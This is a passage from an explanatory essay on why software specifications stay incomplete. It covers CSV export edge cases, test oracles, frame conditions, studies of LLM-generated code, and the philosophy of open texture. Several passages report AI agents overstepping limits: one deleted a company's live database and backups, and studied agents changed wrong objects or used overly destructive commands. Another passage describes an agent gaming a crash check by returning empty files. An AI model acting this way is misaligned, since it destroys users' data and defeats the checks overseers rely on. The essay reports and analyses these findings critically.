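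A C programmer can look up the precondition of `memcpy` and use `memmove` when the buffers overlap, but a request for a CSV export comes with no written preconditions. Nobody would read that request as Keaton reads the C standard. When an ordinary request doesn't mention a case, the omission means something closer to "do something sensible".

### Three cases missing from the CSV request

*A customer's name contains a comma.* If the export writes the name as it stands, an order by "Miller, Sons & Co." produces this row:

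```
1042,Miller, Sons & Co.,2026-03-14,59.90
```

If a name contains a comma, a parser finds five fields instead of four, and the total ends up one column too far to the right. The usual remedy is to put such a field in double quotation marks. The requester's intent is clear here, and the existing check that reads the file back will catch the mistake if the test data includes a name with a comma.

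A bookkeeper requests the orders of a customer who closed their account last month. The shop has deleted the customer's name and address but kept the orders for its tax records. The program might report that there is no such customer, produce a file with blank names, or crash while looking up the name. Somebody has to decide whether the bookkeeper should get the file before more test data can help.

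If an order note begins with an equals sign, it runs as a formula when the bookkeeper opens the exported file in a spreadsheet. The file is still valid CSV and every value reads back exactly, so the export passes its checks. But a malicious shopper could type a formula that displays an innocent-looking link, which sends the contents of other cells to a stranger when the bookkeeper clicks it. A common defense is to put an apostrophe before the equals sign, but then the note no longer reads back as the shopper typed it. If a programmer extended the read-back check to cover notes, the safe program would fail and the dangerous one would pass.

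### The test oracle problem

A program can easily generate 10,000 unusual customer records and run the export on each, but deciding whether the resulting files are right is much harder. A *test oracle* is whatever makes that decision. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) describes the lack of automatic oracles as a bottleneck for automated testing as a whole. It formally defines an oracle as a partial function, which means the oracle may be undefined for some behaviors.

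Barr and colleagues classify test oracles by how they determine whether a program behaved correctly. A *specified* oracle uses a formal specification. A *derived* oracle uses something else the project already has, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. An *implicit* oracle relies on general knowledge about programs, such as the fact that a crash is nearly always a fault. When none of these is available, a person has to judge the output. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that they collected, 317 dealt with specified oracles and only 76 with implicit ones, although most testers in industry have no formal specification to work from.

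*Metamorphic testing* uses a kind of derived oracle that is particularly useful for strange input because nobody has to know the right answer. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, adding a comma to a customer's name should leave every total in the export unchanged, so if a total moves to another column, the program is wrong. Somebody still has to think of the relation between the input change and its effect, but this is perhaps easier than thinking of each case.

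Implicit oracles need even less. They detect crashes, memory leaks, and deadlocks, in which parts of a program wait for one another forever. *Fuzzing* feeds random inputs to a program and reports those that trigger such faults. Barr and colleagues explain that it works because the implicit specification usually holds for all inputs, whereas explicit specifications tend to cover only some. In one study they survey, tests for such general faults, including navigation problems, found anomalies or execution failures in 60% of the web applications examined.

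Barr and colleagues call an oracle *complete* if it accepts all correct behavior and *sound* if it accepts only correct behavior. For the shop, "does not crash" is complete but very far from sound. Of the three cases above, it catches only the deleted customer, and only if the program crashes on the missing name. It isn't complete for every program, because crashing is acceptable in some systems, such as those designed to find crashes. It is also a poor target for a coding agent, which could stop the export from crashing by catching every error and returning an empty file. The fuzzer would then report nothing, and the customer would lose a year of orders without warning.

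That leaves people to judge the output, since they can recognize a wrong file without a definition of one. Random input slows them down, because it is hard to tell what the right output would be for a customer called "x;,=\"7". Barr and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged test results faster and more accurately after a language model had helped make the generated text readable.

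### The requirement that nothing else change

An export that writes a correct file and then marks every order in it as refunded would pass all three original checks. The requester expects the export to leave the orders unchanged but would never think to say so. A requirement that something stay unchanged is called a *frame condition*.

The name "frame problem" comes from artificial intelligence research, where John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed the problem in 1969. McCarthy later described it in *The Frame Problem Today* (1986) as the problem of how to avoid having to state what doesn't change when an action occurs. Moving a toy block normally changes neither its color nor the position of the other blocks, and painting a block doesn't move anything. A person can write all this down for a few actions and properties, but the number of statements grows with the product of the two. A shop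 with 40 operations and 200 stored fields has 8,000 combinations, and for nearly all of them the statement would be "no change". Adding another field means revisiting all 40 operations.

Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995) showed in *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications* that the same problem makes software specifications long and hard to revise. In the solution they adapted from artificial intelligence, the specifier lists the operations that could change each field. For example, if an order's total has changed, somebody must have edited the order or issued a refund. The shop then needs 200 statements, and the export may not change the total because the export isn't on the total's list. Verification languages such as Dafny instead use a "modifies" clause that names everything an operation may change.

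Both are much shorter than 8,000 statements, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a change. "The export modifies nothing" is false of any real export, because an export writes to a log, fills a cache and uses database capacity. The shop owner doesn't mind the log entry, would mind a slow checkout page, and may never have considered whether the customer's "last active" date should change.

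Frame conditions matter more when the program's author can also run commands. In 2026, a coding agent reportedly deleted the live database and backups of the company PocketOS while working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who describe the incident in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested agents on 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting outdated branches of a repository. For each task, they listed the objects the agent should change and those it had to leave untouched, then compared the state of the system before and after. They also wrote each instruction in 32 versions, ranging from fully explicit to mentioning only "the old one" when several objects fitted.

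In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where the agent acted, depending on the agent and model, it crossed a boundary by changing the wrong object, using a broader or more destructive operation than the task needed, or both. Vague descriptions of the target caused the most violations, and hints that a mistake would affect a shared or live system barely made agents more hesitant. These percentages don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because most of the instructions were deliberately vague and the researchers had switched off the prompts that ask a user to approve each command. The researchers could list everything that had to stay untouched only because they had built each small system themselves.

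*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers, and 51% gave "changed more than requested" as a reason for stepping in on an agent's work. *EPISTEME* (2026) proposes something like a modifies clause for each command. The agent must declare what kind of action it is taking and why, and the surrounding software compares the files before and after and records any mismatch. This should expose a command that does more than the agent declared, but not a declared change that the user never wanted, because the agent writes the declaration.

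### Tolerate, reject or avoid surprise

Since nobody can list every strange input, programmers often adopt a general policy for all of them. Suppose the shop imported its oldest orders from another system, and one is dated February 31, 2019.

A *tolerant* export leaves the date blank and carries on. Jon Postel gave the classic statement of this policy in 1980, in a specification of TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols. He advised programmers to be conservative in what their software sends and liberal in what it accepts. With a tolerant export, the customer gets the other 49,999 orders, but the error is passed on too. The accountant may not notice the blank date, and whoever maintains the old system never learns of the fault. Tolerance in one program can also make it necessary in others. Because early web browsers displayed badly formed pages, authors had little reason to correct them,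 and every later browser had to cope with the same mistakes.

Programmers who prefer to *fail fast* would have the export stop at the bad date and report it. This keeps a wrong figure out of a tax return and reveals the error close to its cause. But one faulty order from 2019 now blocks the entire file, and the customer who sees the message can't correct the shop's database. The first Ariane 5 rocket is a well-known warning against this policy. During its flight in 1996, the guidance software was still running a calculation that had no purpose after liftoff. A number in that calculation grew too large for the space reserved for it, so the software reported a failure and shut the guidance unit down. The backup unit had already failed in the same way, and the rocket was lost about 40 seconds into its flight.

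A third policy is to do whatever will least surprise the user. Of the three, this is the closest to what people mean by sensible, but it depends on who the user is. A bookkeeper expects an order note that starts with an equals sign to appear as harmless text, while a programmer who loads the same file into another system expects the exact characters the shopper typed. Similar functions in the same code are some evidence of what programmers expect, and RepoNorm used them to infer what Jinja's filters should do with an empty list. But the bookkeeper may have no expectation about how the program should handle the deleted customer.

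None of these policies suits a whole program. The choice depends on whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer, and on whether the person who sees the error message can act on it. A team can still write a default for one feature, such as "If the export cannot process an order, it leaves the order out, lists its number beside the download button, and never invents a value." This rule covers faults nobody anticipated, and an automated test can check much of it by corrupting orders at random and confirming that each one appears either unchanged in the file or on the list. The rule does not catch the formula, because the export can process that note without an error.

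### An experiment with 72 participants

The alternative to a general policy is to anticipate more cases. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) tested whether making people do this improves the code a language model writes for them.

The study's 72 participants had all taken courses in requirements engineering. Each worked on one of two short Python tasks with the free version of ChatGPT-4o. One task was to suggest start times for a meeting, given a day's calendar and a duration. The only stated requirements were that the times respect "typical working hours" and avoid conflicts. The other task was to decide whether limited resources could satisfy a set of requests.

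The researchers assigned participants at random to three levels of explicitness, with 24 people at each:

- The first group wrote no specification and could prompt the model as they liked.
- The second filled in a light template before coding, with lines for the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions.
- The third filled in a fuller template. It added invariants (properties that must hold in every valid run), behavior that the program must not show, edge cases, and rules for choosing between equally valid results.

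Participants also wrote at least five tests of their own and confirmed that their code passed them. They then predicted how well it would do on hidden tests (33 per task).

| Result | No specification | Light template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests failed, average out of 33 | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| Reduction in failures | – | 8.7% | 47.2% |
| Participants whose code passed all 33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
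| Tests of invariants failed | 92.7% | 85.4% | 31.5% |
| Tests for unsupported assumptions failed | 58.3% | 49.5% | 23.6% |
| Tests of edge cases failed | 48.1% | 47.9% | 31.0% |
| Pass rate that participants expected | 57.5% | 46.0% | 43.3% |
| Actual pass rate | 34.7% | 40.4% | 65.5% |

The light template hardly helped, even though it had lines for constraints and assumptions. People can't easily list their assumptions on request, because they haven't noticed making them. The fuller template's lines are more specific. Someone asked "What must this program never do?" may well think of a double booking that they would miss if asked "What are you assuming?"

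The main result is unlikely to be due to chance. The published statistics imply that scores within a group typically varied by about five tests, while the first and third groups differed by ten. A second analysis, which adjusted for the task, also estimated about half as many failures with the full template. However, its margin of error was wide, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205). The simple comparison deserves more weight because the researchers assigned people at random.

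Onagh and Nayebi's analysis of which parts of a specification matter is less convincing. Submissions whose specifications contained invariants or prohibited behavior had 2.6 times the odds of passing a hidden test, while those with acceptance criteria had only 0.37 times the odds. They suggest that acceptance criteria may be more common in harder specifications. A simpler explanation is that the odds probably reflect which template people used, since only the full template has lines for invariants and prohibited behavior, and only the light one has a line for acceptance criteria. The experiment can't show which lines within a template affected the results.

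The templates also had a mixed effect on how accurately participants estimated their pass rates. Participants without a specification overestimated by about 23 percentage points, those with the full template underestimated by 22, and the light-template group came closest. The two errors have different consequences, since someone who overrates the code may release it, while someone who underrates it will probably test it again. Writing out what could go wrong seems to have made people more aware of possible failures.

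After the first submission, the researchers added a requirement to each task, such as a ban on meetings that start after 15:00 on Fridays. Only eight participants broke something that had worked before, four of them in the full-template group. These numbers are too small to tell whether explicit specifications help or hinder later changes.

Onagh and Nayebi wrote the hidden tests themselves, from the task descriptions and from rules they considered plausible. The tests therefore measure agreement with the researchers about expectations that a test can check, and do not cover readability or speed. A participant who carefully specified working hours of 8:00 to 18:00 could fail a test written for 9:00 to 17:00. The classes of hidden tests also closely match the lines of the full template, which may have favored the third group. The 47.2% is best understood as the benefit of thinking about the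 right kinds of cases before coding, since the researchers can't separate the effect of the written specification from that of the thinking behind it.

The participants were volunteers from a pool of former students, and ChatGPT-4o is far behind current models. A newer model would probably guess more of the expected behavior unaided, which would shrink the benefit. The benefit is unlikely to disappear, though, because a correct specification also raised the success rate of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 in SWE-Proof. Even with the full template, participants' code failed a third of the tests. No list of cases is ever complete, for reasons that involve language as much as programming.

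### Listing what the model assumed

When a request doesn't cover a case, the model writing the code chooses how to handle it, usually without reporting the choice. *DevIntent* (Haing, Vidra and Setty, 2026) measured how often such choices go against what a requester wanted. The study removed some of the stated constraints from 49 short programming problems and turned those constraints into hidden tests. Averaged over the problems, 54.5% of the Claude Sonnet 4.6 programs that passed the visible test broke a hidden constraint, as did 63.5% of the GPT-4.1 programs that passed it.

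These rates depend heavily on which constraints the researchers removed. One problem is to write a function that swaps upper and lower case, with the hidden constraint that a text without letters must come back reversed, which no programmer could guess. Another is to return the unique elements of a list, with the hidden constraint that they be in ascending order, which some people would expect and others wouldn't. Both models always met this same ordering constraint when the task was to find a number's prime factors, because the usual method produces them in ascending order anyway. A single annotator decided what the "true" intent was, so the study provides little evidence of how well models infer what people want.

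Each model wrote five programs per problem. In more than 90% of problems, the programs that passed the visible test either all satisfied the hidden constraints or all broke at least one. This suggests a limit to Lahiri's plan to aim tests at the points where models' programs differ. If the programs all rest on the same assumption, comparing them won't reveal that there was a choice. They would be acceptable under the majority rule in *TestJack*, but the user would still have the wrong program.

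Another approach is to have a model list the choices in its code. In *AssumptionMiner*, Wu (2026) counts something as an implicit assumption if the request does not state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and at least one alternative would also fit the request but behave noticeably differently. In Wu's example, the request is to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. A seven-line solution by GPT-4o returns the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers themselves, stops at the first pair it finds, and returns an empty list if there is none, though it could equally well have raised an error. Even a program this small involves a choice between tolerating and rejecting an input. Of Wu's 180 tasks, 81% involved an assumption about how to handle errors and 86% involved one about what input is valid.

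AssumptionMiner shows these assumptions to the user, who can confirm or change each one, and then rewrites only the affected code. The best combination of open models scored 0.816 at finding assumptions, where 1 means that it found every assumption on a reference list and reported no others. That score counted an assumption as found if its category was right, and it fell to 0.66 when the description also had to match the actual decision. The second score matters more to users, because knowing only that the code makes some assumption about errors leaves them to find out which one.

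The reference list is a weak point because GPT-4o produced it. Two developers checked the assumptions for 30 of the tasks and agreed that 110 of 111 were genuine. This shows that the list contains few false entries, but not that it includes everything a user would care about. The most dangerous assumptions may be the hardest to list. For example, an export that ignores formulas relies on the assumption that no order note starts with an equals sign, but no line of its code reflects that assumption because nobody made it deliberately.

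An agent can also ask questions before it writes any code. *OSFoundry* (2026), a system for building operating systems with AI agents, first analyzes the existing code, then questions the developer about unresolved requirements until both interpret them the same way. Wu objects that these questions are about what might matter, while a list made afterwards shows the choices the model actually made. That is an advantage for small matters such as the empty list, but asking first makes more sense for the deleted customer, since the answer could change which data the export uses and who may request it.

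Both methods use up the user's attention. Wu's tasks average 3.8 assumptions in about 11 lines of code, and at that rate a change of 1,000 lines would contain some 350. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests, which Anthropic treats as a sign of fatigue. Users would probably approve a list of 350 assumptions just as readily, so a tool has to choose the few worth showing. AssumptionMiner has the model rate each assumption's severity as low, medium or high, so the model's own judgment determines which of its assumptions the user is likely to question.

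## Open texture in language, law and code

Lists of strange inputs stay incomplete partly because of a feature of language that the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called *open texture* in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". Words have settled meanings only for the kinds of cases that people have already had to deal with. In 1961 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the term to legal rules. A similar argument, that formal specifications must eventually go wrong, is partly right but needs more than Waismann's point about words.

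### Waismann's cat

Waismann was arguing against the theory that a statement about an ordinary object means the same as some set of statements about what people see, hear and feel. If that were true, enough observations would prove such a statement beyond doubt. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote the passage where he tests this on "There is a cat next door". Someone opens the door and sees the cat, and could also stroke it and make it purr. But suppose the animal then grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. People might call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, and nothing in the meaning of "cat" makes either answer right.

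*Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022) sets out the reasoning in two steps. We can't verify the statement conclusively because "cat" has no complete definition, and that is because nobody can completely describe a real cat. The lengths of a triangle's three sides, by contrast, completely describe its shape, so anything else you say about the shape either follows from them or contradicts them. There is always another fact to add about a cat, and it could be one that makes people unsure whether to call it a cat.

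Shapiro and Roberts say that a predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* for which neither the established use of P nor the nonlinguistic facts determine whether P applies to *a*.

Open texture differs from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because people already hesitate over some piles and some shades. A more precise rule can end the hesitation, as when the shop replaces "quick" with a limit of 3 seconds. Waismann contrasts such words with "gold", a word scientists could define by the lines in the metal's spectrum and apply without hesitation. Yet somebody might discover a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for it but gave off a new kind of radiation. People would then have to decide whether to change the definition. More careful wording can't rule out such cases, because a writer can only address doubts they have thought of.

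Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy gives an example that has actually occurred. "Mother" was a clear term as long as the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Once medicine could separate these roles, and a third woman might bring the child up, it became pointless to ask which was the "real" mother, because people had never had to choose between the roles when using the word.

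*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* faults Waismann's account for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about what people can know. The distinction matters in practice for software because missing facts call for better records, but if the meaning of a requirement is unsettled, someone has to decide what it means.

### No vehicles in the park

Hart's example, from a 1958 article and the 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars, which resemble cars in some respects and not in others. Hart called the plain cases the *core* of the rule and the doubtful ones its *penumbra*. In the penumbra a judge has to use discretion, which means asking what the law ought to be. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles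 in the Park*, explains that Hart was answering the American legal realists, some of whom had concluded from difficult appeal cases that legal rules settle very little. Hart replied that hard cases do exist but are not typical.

Hart also thought that some openness was desirable. Lawmakers have two handicaps, which Hart called relative ignorance of fact and relative indeterminacy of aim. They don't know what combinations of circumstances the future will bring, so they have not fully decided what they want. A council that bans vehicles from a park has cars and buses in mind, and has decided that peace in the park matters more than driving through it. It has not decided whether peace matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because nobody has raised the question. A rule rigid enough to settle the toy car question would do so before anyone had weighed the two. The order with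 a partial refund in the CSV request is similar, since the requester had never considered which total the export should show.

Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the 1958 debate, challenged Hart's account of the core rather than the penumbra. In his example, a group of patriots wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it's far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule covers a case without considering the rule's purpose.

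Schauer thinks the truck was an unfortunate choice, because one could quibble that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle. Another of Fuller's examples works better. A railway station forbids sleeping to stop people from using it as a home, and a passenger nods off late at night while waiting for a delayed train. The passenger is physiologically asleep, so the rule's words clearly apply. Fuller paired this passenger with a man who has settled down in the station with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. This man has not broken the rule, although he is doing exactly what the station wants to prevent.

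In Schauer's reading, Hart was right that language can give a rule clear applications by itself. People understand sentences they have never heard before, which they could not do if words had meaning only in the situation in which someone used them. Fuller's own example depends on this. If the patriots had wanted a bed of poppies as their memorial, there would have been no puzzle, because poppies are clearly not vehicles. Schauer thinks Fuller was also right that a clear application can still produce a foolish result, and that somebody then has to decide what to do about it.

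Schauer therefore separates two kinds of failure. In the first, which he calls *linguistic* open texture, the meaning of the words does not settle whether they apply. The philosopher J. L. Austin imagined a bird that met every test for a goldfinch and then exploded. If a statute protected goldfinches, nobody would know whether it covered this bird. In the second, which Schauer suggests might be *legal* open texture, the meaning is clear but the law gives a bad answer, as with the sleeping passenger.

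Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, argues that Hart was mistaken to suggest that legal rules are always open to new exceptions. Some legal systems allow such exceptions, but others could do without them. A system may leave some bad answers uncorrected to deny judges and police officers the power to rewrite rules whenever they think they know better.

### Hart's idea and Waismann's

Hart credited Waismann with the idea of open texture, but they probably meant different things by it. Bix (1991) argues in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* that Waismann was concerned with how words might become vague in extreme, hypothetical circumstances, whereas Hart was concerned with everyday borderline cases, such as whether roller skates count as vehicles. Bix also argues that Hart defended judicial discretion mainly on policy grounds, rather than on the nature of language.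 On his reading, Hart thought officials should apply rules in a way that leaves room for discretion so that they can treat unforeseen cases reasonably.

Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, goes further, arguing that Waismann and Hart wrote about different phenomena. Thornton partly blames the translation for the confusion. Waismann's German phrase, *Porosität der Begriffe*, means "porosity of concepts", but the English term left out the word "concepts", which made it easy to apply to laws and rules as well. Hart added to the confusion by writing of "vagueness or 'open texture'" without making clear whether these were two things or one.

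The two overlapped in part, since Waismann also compared language with law, in a passage that Bix quotes from *The Principles of Linguistic Philosophy*. Every legal system has gaps, which people usually notice and fill only when particular events reveal them, and Waismann thought that language grows in the same way. In his view, a good concept had to serve the purpose people had devised it for, even if it left some doubts open.

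Explaining problems with software specifications requires both ideas, and they support different conclusions. If a problem comes from the nature of words, no amount of effort will prevent it, but if it comes from a decision about how to apply rules, a team can decide differently and may have good reasons to.

### The argument applied to software

Applied to software, the argument runs as follows:

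1. Requirements use terms about the world, such as "order" and "customer".
2. Such terms have open texture, so a case can arise that their meaning does not settle.
3. A formal specification fixes in advance which cases each term covers.
4. Therefore some case will satisfy the specification and defeat its purpose, or violate the specification and serve its purpose.

The CSV export has a check that the file contains exactly one row for each of the customer's orders. To run it, a programmer has to define "order". The obvious definition is a row in the database's orders table. Then somebody points out that the table also contains orders that customers canceled before paying. If these appear in the file, a customer who adds up the totals will overstate what they spent, so the programmer changes the definition to "a row whose status is not 'canceled'".

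The request was incomplete, which so far has little to do with open texture. Canceled orders are common, anyone who runs a shop knows about them, and one more sentence in the request would have covered them.

A few months later, a customer's lamp arrives broken, and the shop sends another one free of charge. The warehouse can only ship from the table of orders, so a clerk enters the replacement as a new order with a total of zero. To stop the first lamp from counting as delivered, the clerk cancels the original order. The shop keeps the money, since the customer is getting a lamp. The table now contains these rows:

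| Order number | Status | Total | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1042 | canceled | 59.90 | The customer paid for a lamp, which arrived broken |
| 1077 | shipped | 0.00 | The shop sent a free replacement |

The export leaves out order 1042 and lists order 1077. It passes the row-count check, and its total of zero matches the database. But the customer, who needs the file for a tax return, paid 59.90 for a lamp, and the file shows no payment. An export that included order 1042 would meet the customer's need but fail the check. Like Fuller's two men in the station, the two exports show that software can follow a rule and miss its purpose, or break the rule and serve it.

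### Testing the premises

*Requirements use terms about the world.* This is true of the export but not of all software. A request to sort a list of numbers is about numbers, which can't turn out to have been something else. The message formats that 3DGen turns into parsers also avoid the problem, because an internet standard stipulates what counts as a valid message. The computer scientist Terry Winograd used the term "systematic domains" for areas that lie between these cases and the messiest human affairs, where people have clearly defined the relevant objects and relationships beforehand. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) gives warehouse inventories as a relatively systematic domain and conflict negotiations as one that is not. An online shop is much closer to the warehouse, so a simple definition of "order" usually works.

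Such terms have open texture, though some philosophers make an exception for natural kinds. On their view, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of gold, which chemists now identify by its atomic number, so science will settle the strange cases rather than a decision about words. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics behind this view. The exception doesn't help with "order", because orders are a human arrangement and science can't determine whether a free replacement is one.

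The larger difficulty with this premise is that Waismann needed only cases that could happen, while the conclusion about software needs cases that will. The mere possibility of an exploding goldfinch is enough to refute a theory of meaning, but it gives a programmer no reason to change anything. Hart's version of the idea supplies the necessary cases, since he wrote of situations "continually thrown up by nature or human invention". Shops, for example, introduce gift cards, subscriptions and trade-ins, and each may strain a definition that had worked for years.

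A formal specification fixes in advance which cases each term covers. Some formal treatments deliberately leave a term open, but the terms must be fixed if a machine is to run the check without asking anybody. Fixing them is also much of the benefit of a formal specification. An accountant whose own program imports the file every month relies on canceled orders staying out of it. If the export included a canceled order whenever that seemed sensible, the program might count money the shop had refunded. Schauer's defense of clear rules applies here too, and for many exports the benefit will outweigh the occasional missing lamp.

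It does not yet follow that some case will defeat the purpose. Open texture shows only that there can be a case where the meaning of "order" leaves a question open and the specification answers it. That answer, though accidental, may be harmless. If a shop sends a replacement and leaves the original order unchanged, for example, the customer gets the same total from the file with or without the extra row for the replacement.

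The purpose suffers only if it bears on the case and the specification goes against it. That happened with order 1042, but it's hard to say that the *word* failed. The customer chose a lamp, paid for it and had it delivered, and almost anyone would call that an order. The definition went wrong because it treated the status "canceled" as a sign that no purchase had taken place, which stopped being true when the clerk used the status for something else. The case is much more like the sleeping passenger than the goldfinch.

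The free replacement is closer to linguistic open texture, because the customer placed one order and the table shows two. But here the purpose of the export may not settle the question either. If the customer wants the file for an insurance claim, perhaps the replacement should appear at the lamp's full value, or perhaps it should not appear at all. The person who asked for the export was thinking of tax returns and never formed a view on this, so there is not yet a settled purpose for the specification to defeat. Hart calls this indeterminacy of aim.

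The premises support only the weaker conclusion that a specification whose terms describe a changing world can clearly apply to a case and still require a result its writers would reject. It can also settle a question they would have wanted to think about. How often either happens depends mainly on how quickly the business changes and how much of the world the specification describes.

### Are formal terms closed?

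One objection is that the programmer can stipulate in the specification that "order" means a row whose status is not "canceled", leaving nothing to dispute. Waismann would have agreed about mathematical terms, which he described as "closed". If a term like "triangle" can be fixed by stipulation, then a term for rows in a table should be too.

Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, doubts that mathematics was ever so tidy. Take the term "polyhedron", a solid with flat faces. Leonhard Euler noticed that if a polyhedron has V corners, E edges and F faces, then:

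> V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many of each, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians had been proving theorems about polyhedra since antiquity without a definition that settled whether the hollow cube was one. Some dismissed such shapes as "monsters" that were not proper polyhedra. Others restricted Euler's formula to simpler shapes, or looked for a more general theorem that covered them all. In Shapiro's view, nothing in earlier usage made any one of these responses correct, although more than one turned out to be fruitful.

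"Computable" has a similar history. In the early 1930s, when mathematicians began to study the notion closely, it was unclear whether a function counted as computable if working it out would take more particles than the universe contains. It was also unclear how to treat *partial* functions, which have no value for some inputs. On the definition that became standard, a program computes a partial function if it gives the right value wherever there is one and no output anywhere else, typically because it runs forever. Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley object that the program ought to register that there is no value. Shapiro answers that the older notion of computability did not determine which definition was correct.

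The average value of a customer's orders is also a partial function, and by the standard definition a program that hangs on a customer with no orders has computed it correctly. A shop owner would agree with Oliver and Smiley. The standard definition made a rich mathematical theory possible, so it isn't mistaken, but people devised it for a different purpose.

Mathematicians eventually gave both terms rigorous definitions, and Shapiro thinks these definitions appear to be free of open texture. So stipulation seems to close a term, but it can't guarantee that the closed term matches the one people were using before. According to Shapiro, there may be no sharp answer to whether the 1930s notion of computability is the same as today's.

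Mathematicians can accept that because they can study the new concept instead of the old one, but the shop can't. "A row whose status is not 'canceled'" is a closed definition, but the customer with the broken lamp asked for their orders, not for a list of such rows. Whether the rows still match the orders is a question about the shop, and stipulating a definition does not settle it.

Shapiro and Roberts mention three ways to deal with a new case: the community can decide it, let the word have two meanings, or coin new terms, such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". Programmers often do best with new terms. The shop could replace "order" with "purchase", which records what a customer agreed to pay for, and "shipment", which records what the warehouse sends. The lamp is then one purchase and two shipments, and the export lists purchases. These terms will cover every broken lamp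 from now on, but they will need revising if the shop starts renting lamps out.

### The model and the world

A different objection is that a program receives data of a fixed type, not the orders, cats or trucks themselves. Suppose an order's status can take five values and its total can be any amount from 0.00 to 99,999.99. That allows 10 million totals and 50 million combinations of status and total. Because the number of combinations is finite and a short rule can cover them all, no unforeseen input is possible.

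This is correct about the data, but an unforeseen event can produce the same data as a foreseen one. A shipped order with a total of zero might be a free replacement, a prize, a programmer's test or a pricing mistake. If the rows are otherwise alike, the export has to treat them alike, whatever its specification.

Smith gives the example of traffic lights that use detectors under the road to sense the metal in waiting cars. The input is about as bounded as an input can be, and the programmers could have specified the right response to every possible signal without ever thinking of bicycles. But a bicycle may not contain enough metal to trigger the detector, so the cyclist waits at a red light even though the system is working as designed.

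Types do help in two ways. Adding a "reason" column to the table would let the export distinguish a replacement from a prize, although somebody would still have to decide whether a replacement belongs in the file. And if the shop adds a new status such as "replaced", some programming languages can report every place in the code that doesn't yet handle it, so a programmer has to consider the case before the program runs. But both remedies depend on somebody having noticed that the case deserves its own value, and the clerk who canceled order 1042 used one that already existed.

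For Smith, the underlying problem is that every program works through a *model*, a simplified picture of the world that includes some features and ignores the rest. The model for a drug-dosing program might include a patient's weight but not their taste in music. Nobody could write the program without such omissions. The formal specification and the program both describe things in terms of the model, so a proof of correctness shows only that the two agree, not that the model fits the world. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness" when describing such proofs.

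The paper opens with a case where the model did not fit. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar signals had bounced off the rising moon. Officials judged an attack unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, and they did not retaliate. Nobody had proved the warning system correct, but Smith argues that a proof would probably not have helped. The designers had not thought of the moon, so it would have been missing from the specification too.

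Some specifications fail even though all their terms are closed. Smith also describes a program that has to factor a number C and is specified to return numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which is as useless as the empty list that satisfied the specification for sorting. If the programmer forbids 1, the program may return −1 and −14. Requiring both numbers to be greater than 1 rules out the useless answers, but leaves no possible answer for a prime such as 13. Nothing unforeseen in the outside world caused these problems, and the programmer can repair the specification by thinking harder about the arithmetic.

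Thinking harder helps less with Smith's refrigerator example. A contract requires a refrigerator to keep its interior between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, use no more than 200 watts, cost less than $100 to make and hold half a cubic meter. A sufficiently cool plastic bag might satisfy it, as might a refrigerator that fires projectiles when somebody opens the door. The contract also excludes good refrigerators, because a customer could put a running toaster inside one, or unplug it, and complain that the temperature was wrong. To prevent this, the contract would also have to specify normal use, which depends on the kitchen, the customer and the electricity supply.

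Parts of Smith's paper are out of date. In 1985 the best verification methods could handle programs of a few hundred lines, and Smith wrote that computer programs have no common sense. Coding agents now fill in many unstated expectations, and one might well ask what the export should do about replacements. That helps while the agent is writing the code, but the finished export applies whatever definition it was given, row by row, and no agent is present when the clerk cancels order 1042.

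The point about models has held up better. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in a column quoted in a blog post by egdaylight, writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, and that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent. Formal specifications are still useful. Smith thought that even trying to prove a program correct was worthwhile, because it forces people to make their model explicit and exposes many errors on the way. A written model is also easier to compare with the shop than one that exists only in a programmer's head.

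### How much the core covers

The most practical objection is that most of the cases software handles are core cases. Hart himself made this point against the realists. Karl Llewellyn, one of the realists, conceded something similar when he compared the place of litigated cases among all disputes to that of homicidal mania in normal life. Programmers also hear mainly about the cases that went wrong, because nobody files a bug report about the 50,000 orders that appeared in the file correctly.

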